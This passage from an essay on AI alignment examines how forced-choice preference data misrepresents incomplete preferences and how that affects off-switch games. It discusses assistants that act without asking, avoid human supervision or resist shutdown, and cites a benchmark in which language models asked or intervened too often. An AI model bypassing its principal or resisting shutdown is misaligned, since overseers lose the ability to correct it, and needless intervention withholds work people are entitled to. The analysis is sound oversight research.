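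More recent datasets often remove the choice to abstain. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons of language-model answers. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair. The developers kept the three judgments that agreed most and averaged them. They did not train reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero.

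This procedure can turn indecision into agreement. Suppose everyone judging a pair is undecided and tosses a coin to decide which answer to call slightly better. With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. With five annotators, at least three will always agree, so the procedure always produces a winner. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did not let annotators declare ties either. It encouraged them to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of long reports and relied on a majority vote among at least three people to handle the ambiguity.

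Other projects allow ties and then discard them. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) let listeners declare a tie so that they wouldn't have to choose at random. They declared ties in 25% of judgments about sound quality and 19% of judgments about musicality, and the analysis excluded all of these ties. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose a tie or "both bad / cannot judge". The second label comes closer to incomparability, but it also covers pairs in which both answers are wrong, and the audit used it to evaluate models, not to train them.

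Discarding undecided answers and counting them as half-votes both assume something about how people would have chosen if forced to. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested these assumptions in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty participants had to choose a patient. Another 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 cases.

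| How the votes count | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% |
| Other group, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Other group, coin flips split equally | 77% |

Neither treatment reproduces the forced choices. If the people who had to choose and the people who could flip a coin were otherwise alike, forcing a choice would have turned about 71% of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. Many people evidently leaned toward one patient but didn't think that should decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did so. A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a strong preference that most people didn't act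 on when they had an alternative.

### Why a tie label isn't enough

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties more than 50 years ago. Rao and Kupper's version of 1967 adds a threshold of perception, so that a judge names a winner only when the difference seems large enough. In Davidson's version of 1970, with d for the difference in scores, the probability of a tie is

ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν),

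where a larger ν makes ties more common. In both versions, ties are likeliest when the scores are equal.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) used such a model for reward learning, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applied both versions to direct preference optimisation. Developers still use the approach. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for videos often gave clearly different scores to the two videos in a tied pair, and that a version with ties brought those scores closer together. Closer scores are an improvement if the two videos really are equally good.

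If people can express indecision only by choosing "tie", however, incomparable pairs get the same label as equally good ones. With three offers, a tie model can still match the freelancer's answers by placing B halfway between A and A+ on a single scale and treating differences below a threshold as ties, as with Luce's coffee drinker.

The model cannot reproduce her answers once we include the fourth offer, B+. Suppose she ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, answers "tie" for the other four pairs, and compares each pair equally often. Her answers treat the two kinds of job alike, so the best fit gives A and B the same score, and A+ and B+ the same higher score. A+ then leads B by exactly as much as it leads A, so the model must make the same prediction for both pairs. At best, it predicts "A+ is better" half the time and "tie" half the time for each pair, even though she always ranks A+ above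 A and always answers "tie" for A+ and B.

Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction. A person with one utility function may fail to notice a small difference between options, and may then make a mistake if she has to choose. Someone with several conflicting utilities can see the differences, so her forced choice is neither right nor wrong.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, show that ties mean more than one thing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs, which supports reading ties as near-equality. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict a tie better than the closeness of the models' ratings does. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings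 made predictions 1–3% more accurate, even when ties were among the outcomes to be predicted. The findings are compatible, because evenly matched models can tie more often on average while any particular tie depends mostly on the question. When both models answer an easy question correctly, they are truly tied, but a tie on a subjective question may not mean the answers are equal.

McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. In a second study, they fitted a separate model to each of the 106 people who answered "flip a coin" at least once in 40 comparisons.

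| A person is undecided when | Best fit for |
|---|---|
| the patients' utilities are close | 29 people |
| both patients have high utility | 22 people |
| the patients' utilities are far apart | 11 people |
| both patients have low utility | 8 people |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 people |

General-purpose models fitted the other 36 best. Only the first explanation matches the assumptions of a tie model, and it was the best fit for about a quarter of the group.

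The last explanation is closest to the job seeker's rule, and its failure counts against the strict form of that rule. With three unrelated features, one patient beats another on all three only a quarter of the time, but people in the first study were willing to choose in 70% of cases, so they evidently traded some features against others. None of the models combined trade-offs with incomparability, because each represented a person as either having one overall utility function or comparing feature by feature. For people who had to choose, models that attribute indecision to small utility gaps predicted new answers as well as models that attribute it to large ones, so forced choices alone reveal little about why someone was undecided.

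### A separate label for incomparability

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a person give any of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They assume that she has several utilities, one for each objective, and treat "incomparable" as evidence that these conflict. They set three conditions for a suitable model:

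- If one option is far better on every objective, a preference for it should be the likeliest answer.
- If the options are equal on every objective, "equal" should be likeliest.
- If each option is far better on some objective, "incomparable" should be likeliest.

Their *multi-objective Bradley–Terry model* gives each answer a score. With two objectives, let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which the first option leads the second on each objective, with negative values where it trails.

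| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (g₁ + g₂) / 2 |
| Second is better | −(g₁ + g₂) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ · \|g₁ − g₂\| / √2 + β |

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. The parameters α and β set how readily the person says "equal" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With more objectives, the incomparability score uses the standard deviation of the leads. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to Davidson's tie model, and removing the "equal" answer as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

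Applied to the job offers with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, it gives:

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| A+ and B | 5% | 4% | 13% | 78% |
| A+ and A | 19% | 16% | 47% | 17% |
| A+ and A, all values multiplied by 50 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

A small improvement to A barely changes its comparison with B, as it should. But in the third row, "equal" is the most likely answer, because leads of 0.1 are tiny compared with α. The model can correct this because it learns the scale of the utilities from her answers. Multiplying all the values by 50 makes her preference for A+ clear and leaves both comparisons with B almost certain to be incomparable. At any fixed scale, though, some improvements are too small to produce a clear preference, and the condition about equal options makes this unavoidable.

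The parameter γ also determines which trade-offs count as conflicts. When the differences are large and γ is 0.5, the model predicts a preference only if the gain on one objective is about six times the loss on the other. As γ rises towards 0.707, this ratio grows without limit, until an offer must be better on both values to be preferred. Above 0.707, the model can label two offers incomparable even though one is better on income and equal on free time. The formula can describe people who accept some trade-offs but not others, as the kidney study suggests many do.

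### Why training becomes harder

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score difference, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. If scores are also linear in known features, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their three conditions can have such a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

To see why, suppose that the first option leads by x on one objective and trails by x on the other, and let x run from very negative to very positive. Suppose also that the loss for each answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, is convex along this line. A convex curve can't rise toward an end where it levels off, so one that levels off at both ends must be flat.

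1. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above ¼. Its loss levels off at both ends and is therefore flat, which means that its probability is some constant c along the whole line.
2. At x = 0 the options are equal, so "equal" must be likelier than c. Hence c is below ½.
3. If the probability of "equal" levelled off above zero at either end, convexity would prevent it from falling on the way there. It would still exceed c at that end, where "incomparable" should be likeliest. So it must fall to zero at both ends.
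4. The two strict preferences then share the remaining 1 − c at each end. Neither can be as large as c, so each is above 1 − 2c, which is positive. Their losses level off at both ends too, so their probabilities are also constant.
5. These three constants add up to 1 at the ends, and so they do everywhere. Nothing is left for "equal" at x = 0, which contradicts step 2.

In practice, training may get stuck on utilities that are not the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error. One part shrinks as the data grow, but another is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data don't reduce it. With two objectives, they can avoid the second part by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex ones. They leave the case of three objectives open.

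A reward model that fits a person's choices perfectly may still not reveal what she values. With two objectives, her answers determine the utilities except for which utility belongs to which objective and how strongly they conflict. The strength of the conflict is unknown because a stronger conflict with a correspondingly lower γ gives the same predictions. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. Her answers always determine the sum of the utilities, so a developer can at least find which option is best when every objective counts equally.

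The method also requires knowing the number of objectives in advance, which is reasonable for a car that has to balance speed and safety but much less so for an assistant that answers any question. Drago and colleagues guarantee that a preference is more likely than incomparability when one option is better on every objective, but this guarantee holds only for two or three objectives. Their results are mainly theoretical, illustrated in a small grid world, and assume that utilities are linear in known features. Nobody has yet shown that people give the four answers consistently enough for the model to work on real data.

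### Is a single score good enough?

A developer could reply that none of this matters much. The freelancer finds both A and B acceptable, so she has no complaint if an assistant always picks B. Aumann's function also gives incomparable options arbitrary scores, and maximizing it still selects a maximal option. The reward model only has to rank A+ above A.

If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted model ranks A+ above A. Whenever A beats another offer at a given weight, A+ beats it too, so A+ wins at least as often as A against every rival, and it also wins its direct comparisons with A. The highest-scoring option is therefore always maximal. The single score misdescribes her preferences but doesn't lead to a bad choice.

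Real data are rarely balanced, because people compare only a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. Suppose the freelancer never compares A+ with A directly, and the data contain only these three comparisons:

- A beats B+ 48.75% of the time.
- B+ beats B 95% of the time.
- B beats A+ 48.75% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry model can now fit every figure exactly. It gives A almost the same score as B+, and A+ almost the same score as B. Since B+ is far above B, the model predicts that she will take A over A+ about 94% of the time, although A+ is better on both values. The fit is perfect, so the developer can't see the error from the data. In practice, the error would probably be smaller, because a neural network usually gives similar outputs similar scores, and A and A+ are nearly identical. The network would then have to fit some of the other comparisons less well.

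Training can also magnify a small false difference. In Raheja and Pochhi's formula for the ideal result of the final stage, the frequency of each output is proportional to its original frequency times e^(score / penalty weight). If A and B were equally common at first and the penalty weight is 0.1, B's false lead of 0.65 makes it more than 600 times as common as A, even though the freelancer would choose each half the time.

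A single score is safest where one standard settles the comparison, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It also works if a person weighs her values in a fixed way, because her preferences then lie on one scale. Pukdee and colleagues add the case where developers generate the winning and losing outputs independently, for instance with one system that produces good answers and another that produces bad ones. Such data always fit the formula because of how the developers made the pairs, but they may contain few of the comparisons that people find hard.

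The approximation is least reliable for advice about careers, medical treatment or how to divide one's time, where several values conflict and the person may have no fixed way to weigh them. A good fit to forced choices doesn't rule this out, as the reversed ranking of A and A+ shows. Annotators who disagree can produce the same pattern even if each has a complete ranking, so we can't tell from pooled data whether the conflict is within people or between them.

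## Will an AI assistant defer to a person whose preferences are incomplete?

A reward model's false ranking of A and B does little harm if the person still makes the final choice. But an assistant acting on her behalf has to decide whether to let her make that choice. Suppose the freelancer has offer B and her assistant could swap it for A+. The assistant can accept A+ without asking her, keep B, or ask her to choose. Its decision depends on how sure it is of her preferences and how reliably it expects her to choose, and forced choices can make her look less reliable than she is.

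### The off-switch game

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed giving the system a different goal. It should try to get the person what she values, while being unsure what that is. Their robot has three moves:

- act at once, which is worth U to the person, an amount the robot doesn't know;
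- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. If she declines, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

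Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses what is better for her, asking is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A confident robot still has an incentive to ask, but a weaker one. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

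The argument depends on her answer carrying information. If she answered at random, asking would only average the value of acting and the value of doing nothing, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For cases in between, suppose the robot's estimate of U is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. The gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two moves, is then

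Δ = v · S − |m| · C.

S is the average rate at which her chance of approving the action rises with its true value, and C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done. Uncertainty raises the value of asking her, and unreliable answers lower it.

Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted.

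### Learning from her choices first

The original game does not say where the robot's beliefs about the person come from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilt it as a game in which chance first decides what the action is worth, but Benavoli and colleagues object that the robot in that version still doesn't learn from her choices. They also find it unrealistic that its irrational person always picks the worse option. They use a signalling game instead, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. It has four steps:

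1. Chance gives the person a utility function and a set of random errors. The assistant sees neither.
2. She sends a message, which is a record of her choices between pairs of options.
3. The assistant uses the record to update its beliefs about her utility function. It then implements a new option x, keeps the status quo o, or asks.
4. If it asked, she allows x or keeps o.

Both players receive the person's utility. In the paper's example, she works for an online retailer and must decide whether to refund a customer. The assistant's suggestion is x, and the status quo is what she would have done without it.

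The assistant represents its beliefs with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For any two options, this comes down to a normally distributed estimate of each score, with a correlation between them. She chooses x over o if

u(x) + n(x) > u(o) + n(o),

where u is her utility function and the n's are independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. Her chance of choosing x is therefore Φ((u(x) − u(o)) / (√2·σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In practice this is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, and like that formula it has the same amount of noise for every pair.

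Benavoli and colleagues call her rational if σ is zero and boundedly rational otherwise. Their Proposition 1 covers four cases.

| | Assistant certain of her utilities | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Asking ties with the better of the other two moves | Asking is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is never optimal | Depends on the amounts of uncertainty and error |

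The results in the left column follow from averaging. If the assistant knows both scores and she picks x with probability p, asking is worth p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(o). This equals the higher score if she always picks the better option or the scores are equal, and is lower otherwise. In the top right, asking gets her the higher of two scores the assistant doesn't know, and the average of the higher score is never below the higher of the two averages. The result in the bottom right depends on both effects, which the formula for Δ combines.

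So if the person sometimes errs, the assistant will ask her only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but here the uncertainty comes from learning her utilities from data. Benavoli and colleagues infer that designers should not use models that give only a single best guess of a person's utility, as standard neural networks do. They also interpret a failure to ask as avoiding human supervision. This interpretation is defensible even when the assistant only accepts a job offer, because in the game she gets no later chance to stop it.

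Two more results matter when options are incomparable. If answering is any burden to a person, an assistant that is certain of her utilities never asks, even if she never errs, because it can already predict her answer. She also has no reason to mislead the assistant about her preferences, since they have the same objective. But someone who finds two options incomparable cannot answer honestly if the only permitted answers are "x" and "o".

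### How conflict comes to look like error

Benavoli and colleagues then consider a fully rational person with two utilities who must always choose one option. Like the freelancer, she weighs one value against the other with a weight that varies from choice to choice. Her weight follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, instead of being spread evenly over that range. The distribution has average t and strength s. The researchers interpret t as the weight she intends to use, and the greater s is, the closer she stays to t.

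Let g₁ be the amount by which x leads y on income and g₂ the amount by which it leads on free time, with negative numbers where it trails. If her weight on income is t + e this time, x leads overall by

[t·g₁ + (1 − t)·g₂] + e·(g₁ − g₂).

The first part is the gap between the two options at her intended weight, and it never changes. The second part varies with e. For a large s, e is approximately normal with standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t)/s), so she picks x over y with probability

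Φ( [t·g₁ + (1 − t)·g₂] / (τ·|g₁ − g₂|) ).

This is the formula for a person who has one utility, the weighted average, and makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair. The errors grow with |g₁ − g₂|, which is large when one option is much better on income and the other is much better on free time.

If the intended weight is 0.5 and the strength is 100, τ is 0.05, so her weight stays between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time.

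| Comparison | Lead on income | Lead on free time | Gap in weighted score | Noise | First option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | always |
| A+ and B | 4.1 | −3.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and B | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |

A lead of 0.1 settles the choice between A+ and A but not between A+ and B, so no single noise level can fit both figures. The formula has the same form as He and Natenzon's moderate utility, with τ·|g₁ − g₂| as the distance, except that this distance can be zero for two different options. The freelancer's weights, spread evenly from 0 to 1, also follow a beta distribution, with a mean of 0.5 and a strength of only 2, which lowers the 60% to 51.25%.

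Benavoli and colleagues combine this lemma with Proposition 1 to show that a rational person forced to choose between incomparable options appears to make errors, so an assistant that is certain of her utilities will never ask her. They conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because their data come from forced choices.

### Will it ask about the job?

Suppose the assistant is certain that A+ scores 4.1 and B scores 4.0, and knows how much her choices vary.

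- If it accepts A+ for her, she gets 4.10.
- If it does nothing, she keeps B and gets 4.00.
- If it asks, she takes A+ 60% of the time and keeps B 40% of the time, which averages 4.06.

The assistant therefore accepts A+ without asking, which avoids a loss of only 0.04. With noise of 0.4, the loss from asking never exceeds about 0.07, whatever the gap between the scores, because she overrules the assistant less often as the gap grows.

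A little uncertainty about the gap reverses the decision. If the assistant still expects a gap of 0.1 and the noise in her choices is still 0.4, asking becomes better than accepting A+ at once when the standard deviation of the gap exceeds about 0.22. With a standard deviation of 1, she would approve A+ about 54% of the time, and the gap would average 0.79 when she did. Asking therefore gains about 0.42 over the status quo, while accepting A+ at once still gains 0.10. In the formula for Δ, the uncertainty adds 0.37 in favour of asking and her unreliability subtracts 0.05.

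Greater conflict raises that threshold. If the two jobs had leads of 40.1 and −39.9 instead of 4.1 and −3.9, the gap in weighted score would still be 0.1, but the noise would be 4. The assistant would then need a standard deviation of about 0.7 before it asked, and at a standard deviation of 1, asking would gain only 0.15. For a given amount of uncertainty, an assistant that treats conflict as error is least likely to ask about the choices people find hardest. In practice, it might be more uncertain about those choices, which would make it more likely to ask.

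### Error, mood or no ranking

The calculation scores every outcome at her intended weight. If she keeps B in a month when she happens to weigh free time more heavily, the assistant counts that as a loss of 0.1. She may not consider it a loss. Her choices are the same under at least three accounts of what she wants.

| What the varying weight means | Gain from accepting A+ | Gain from asking | Better move |
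|---|---|---|---|
| She wants what the intended weight favours and sometimes errs | 0.10 | 0.06 | accept |
| She wants what her weight favours at the time | 0.10 | 0.21 | ask |
| She has no ranking and uses the weight only to pick | +4.1 income, −3.9 free time | +2.5 income, −2.3 free time | neither |

On the second account, she never errs and the assistant doesn't know this month's weight in advance, so asking is optimal for the usual reason. On the third account, asking amounts to a 60–40 lottery between the two jobs. That lottery is neither better nor worse for her than A+, so the assistant has no reason to avoid asking.

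The lemma needs the first account, which is hard to reconcile with incomparability. If she really intends to weigh income and free time equally, she has a complete ranking, with A+ on top and A and B tied below it, and it is reasonable to call her departures from it errors. If she has no such ranking, the average of her weights only describes how she picks, and the assistant has no good reason to maximise it. Benavoli and colleagues themselves say that she can't be considered irrational, because her choices still satisfy weaker consistency rules. She appears unreliable only because the assistant assumes a single utility.

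### Letting her say that she can't compare

The proposed remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable, and to have the assistant learn several utilities and score outcomes on each separately. In a demonstration, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover two invented utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

People would have to use the new "can't compare" button as intended. Drago and colleagues warn that incomparability is not the same as abstention. They cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found in 1992 that people put off a choice more often when the options conflict more, and by Ravi Dhar, who found in 1997 that people also do so when the options are similarly attractive. People might therefore press the button for some ties as well.

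With several utilities, the payoff of each move is a list of numbers, one for each. One move *dominates* another if it is better on every utility. When the assistant asks, the person accepts x if x is better on all her utilities, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Proposition 5 gives four cases that match the earlier ones.

| | Assistant certain of her utilities | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
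| She never errs | Asking is never dominated | Asking is never dominated |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is always dominated | Depends on the case |

Benavoli and colleagues say that this recovers Proposition 1, since a rational person can no longer look irrational just because she was forced to choose. But the job offer example shows how much weaker a guarantee "never dominated" is than "optimal".

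Suppose the assistant knows her utilities exactly. If it accepts A+, she gets (6.1, 2.1). If it does nothing, she keeps B and gets (2, 6). If it asks, she declines because A+ is not better on both values, and she again gets (2, 6). None of the three moves dominates another, so the assistant may accept A+ without asking, although it knows she would have declined. In Proposition 1, by contrast, an assistant that was certain of a rational person's preferences might skip the question, but only to do what she would have approved anyway. If answering the question about A+ leaves her even slightly worse off on both values, asking is worse than doing nothing, so the assistant has a reason never to ask about a conflict it already knows of.

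According to the paper, the robot remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. But doing nothing leaves her with B, so it isn't neutral. It is also one of the assistant's three moves, and nothing in the model selects it over the others. A designer could add a rule that the assistant asks whenever asking is not dominated, but its deference would then come from that rule, when it was supposed to follow from the proposition.

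### A gap in the proof

Proposition 5, as stated, is false for an uncertain assistant. Suppose the person's current job scores (4, 4), and the assistant thinks a new one is equally likely to score (10, 0) or (0, 10) for her. She won't prefer the new job in either case, so if the assistant asks, she keeps (4, 4). If it accepts the new job without asking, she gets (5, 5) on average. Accepting without asking is better on average for both values, so asking is dominated even though she never errs.

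The proof applies the argument from Proposition 1 to each utility separately. That would work if asking got her both the higher income and the greater amount of free time. But she has to take one whole job, and when each job is better in one respect, she keeps the one she has. The problem remains with the normally distributed estimates in the paper's model. If the assistant expects x to be better by 1 on each of two values, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1, acting gains 1 on each value and asking gains only 0.91. Asking does better than acting only when the standard deviation exceeds about 2.3. With a single utility and a person who never errs, asking would do better under any uncertainty.

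Benavoli and colleagues add that their results hold when one option is strictly better than the other. If one of the two options is certain to be better on every utility, and it is only unclear which, asking gets the person the higher value on each utility and the proof works. But the two options are then comparable, so the guarantee covers only cases where no remedy for incomparability was needed.

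The choice in the (4, 4) example is the one that divided philosophers over Negative Dominance. Even if Francis and Gustafsson are right that she should prefer the gamble, an assistant that reasons this way will give her a job it knows she would not prefer to the one she had.

Whether the assistant defers depends largely on what happens when she answers "incomparable". The earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), defines a payoff for asking only when one option is better on every utility. The newer version assumes that she otherwise keeps the status quo. Suppose she instead lets the assistant go ahead unless x is worse on every utility. Asking is then at least as good as acting, because she blocks x only when that helps her on every utility. But doing nothing can dominate asking. If her current job scored (6, 6), she would let the assistant go ahead in both cases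 and get (5, 5) on average.

The claim holds if the assistant chooses the default case by case. Before asking, it uses its own estimates to compare x with the status quo. If one option is better on average for every utility, that option becomes the default when she answers "incomparable"; otherwise, either can be the default. Asking is then never dominated. If the default is x, for example, then for every utility asking is at least as good as acting, so doing nothing could dominate asking only if it also dominated acting, and in that case x would not have been the default. This still doesn't make asking optimal, and an assistant whose estimates favour x will do x whenever she answers "incomparable".

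The way a model scores an undecided answer can also determine the result by itself. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with a single utility who, like Luce's coffee drinker, can't tell close scores apart. They represent the outcome of asking her as a set containing both scores, and subtract a small penalty for imprecision. An assistant that is certain of the scores then never asks about such a pair, because even the better score minus the penalty is below what it can get by acting. Proposition 5 has no such penalty. With one, doing nothing would dominate asking about A+ and B there too.

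They expect an assistant to ask more often when it has to learn several utilities, because several are harder to estimate than one and so leave it more uncertain. This is plausible, and the example with normal estimates supports it when the uncertainty is large, but they have neither proved nor tested it.

### A test of uncertainty

The paper's simulation concerns a different part of its argument. Each of the 1,000 runs drew a utility function at random and used it to generate 30 noisy choices. An assistant then estimated the function and decided whether to act, do nothing or ask. The simulation compared four methods of estimation. One kept only the most probable function, much as an ordinary neural network would. The other three also tracked the uncertainty, using approximations that ranged from quick and rough to slow and accurate.

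The assistant with a single best guess never asked, as it had to, because an assistant without uncertainty never gains by asking someone who errs (Proposition 1). The other three all asked in some runs and made similar decisions. This second result is more useful, because exact updating is often too slow, and here a rough approximation was good enough.

Every simulated person had a single utility function and chose with the same noise for every pair of options. None had conflicting values or could say that two options were incomparable, so the simulation tests whether the assistant needs uncertainty, but not whether it needs to allow for incomplete preferences. To test that, researchers could train one assistant on forced choices and another on choices that include "incomparable", then count how often each overrides people who have several utility functions.

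### Other reasons not to ask

Even when preferences are complete, the guarantee for a rational person rests on assumptions that may fail. Neth points out that the assistant may misunderstand the answer. When the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, asking beats booking by only 0.5. If Rob sometimes mistakes her "yes" for "no" or the reverse, the value of asking falls by 0.41 for each percentage point of error, so an error rate of just over 1.2% would make him book without asking. Benavoli and colleagues reply that their model already allows for errors, because people in it state the wrong preference with some probability. It does, but with such errors asking is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile.

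Neth also argues that some reasonable ways of making decisions lead an assistant to avoid free information. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid it because the evidence could be misleading, and so may one that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The paper's reply is that what the assistant learns is separate from how it learns, so it can use ordinary precise probabilities to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. This addresses the learning but not the decision that follows. An assistant that scores outcomes on several utilities and never combines them has incomplete preferences of its own about whether to ask, and the (4, 4) example shows that it can turn down free advice from a person who never errs.

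The assistant may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the two players different information and finds that, under the best strategy, the AI sometimes avoids being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. The signalling game instead assumes that both players start with the same beliefs about the person's possible utilities, which its paper acknowledges is unlikely in real applications.

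These results are all about ideal agents, and current language models may behave differently. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask when they should. In some of their tasks, such as choosing a flat for a group, they hid one comparison between two options. The model should act if the same choice is best whichever way that comparison goes, and ask otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 93% of 4,320 tasks, which also covered unclear objectives and impossible constraints. Of its 321 failures, 303 came in tasks where it should have acted, as did 468 of the 551 failures by Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet.

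So these models asked or otherwise intervened too often, whereas the theory predicts that an overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the instructions. Li and colleagues built pairs of similar tasks in which only one required the model to intervene. GPT-6 Astra decided both tasks correctly in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain. The models had no stake in the outcome and no way to act secretly, so the results are weak evidence about whether an assistant would avoid supervision.

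The person also had a preference in each hidden comparison. An assistant that doesn't know whether the freelancer prefers A+ to B can consider each possible ranking, see that they favour different jobs, and ask her which she prefers. If she has no preference, asking doesn't settle the choice, and the assistant still needs a rule for what to do next.

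## What could AI designers use instead of a single utility function?

An assistant that learns the freelancer can't rank offers A (income 6, free time 2) and B (income 2, free time 6) still has to decide how to handle them. Its designers could change how it models her preferences, or give it an aim other than satisfying them. Some researchers also want AI systems to have incomplete preferences of their own, because a system with no preference about how long it runs would have no reason to resist shutdown.

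### Scores, shortlists and norms

The least disruptive option is to keep one utility function and treat it as an approximation. Self-driving cars already work this way. Wang describes planning software that combines weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and no one claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks. For the freelancer, the approximation is harmless when the choice is between A and B, but it can make an assistant take A+ over B without asking her.

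The assistant could also use the maximality rule to make a shortlist, which would contain A, B and the compromise C (3, 3), and ask her to choose from it. Wang gives a real example in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers between US regions. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, how much access varied by region and how far the organs travelled. They identified the undominated policies and let policymakers choose among them. This approach suits one-off decisions that people have time to discuss, but a car can't ask its driver to choose from a shortlist at every junction.

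In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. They propose this even though they accept that utilities with several components, or with intervals in place of exact numbers, can model incomplete preferences. They think learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

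When the freelancer answers "can't compare", norms can supply the missing rule for what the assistant should do, without ranking the jobs. A good human assistant would not accept a job on his employer's behalf before she had made up her mind. He would explain how the offers differ, find out when they expire and leave the decision to her.

Wang objects that norms can leave options incomparable too. A good assistant saves his employer trouble and also leaves important decisions to her. If A+ expires in an hour and she is asleep, these norms conflict, and there may be no exact rate at which to trade them off. The objection is correct, but norms can be useful without removing every gap, because they often settle whether the assistant should ask or act when her preferences don't. Wang also worries that norms depend more on experts than preference data does and are therefore less democratic. Zhi-Xuan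 and colleagues would presumably reply that this is why the people affected should negotiate the norms.

### Gaps that look like ties

Wang thinks scores and shortlists have a common flaw, which is that neither can distinguish incomparable options from equal ones.

A weighted sum cannot represent incomparability, because it either ranks two options or scores them equally. A shortlist of undominated options can keep both, but it would do so for almost anyone, whether or not they find the options incomparable. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One consumer may find them exactly equal and another may find them incomparable, but the shortlist keeps both bundles for both consumers because neither bundle dominates the other. Shortlists also keep pairs that nobody finds hard to compare. If the objectives are preventing atrocities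 and eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated.

Suppose a second freelancer always trades income for free time one for one. She finds job offers A and B exactly equal, so she prefers A+ to B. Yet she gets the same shortlist of A+ and B as the first freelancer, who has no preference between them. The shortlist matches the first freelancer's preferences only because that freelancer refuses every trade-off, which few people do.

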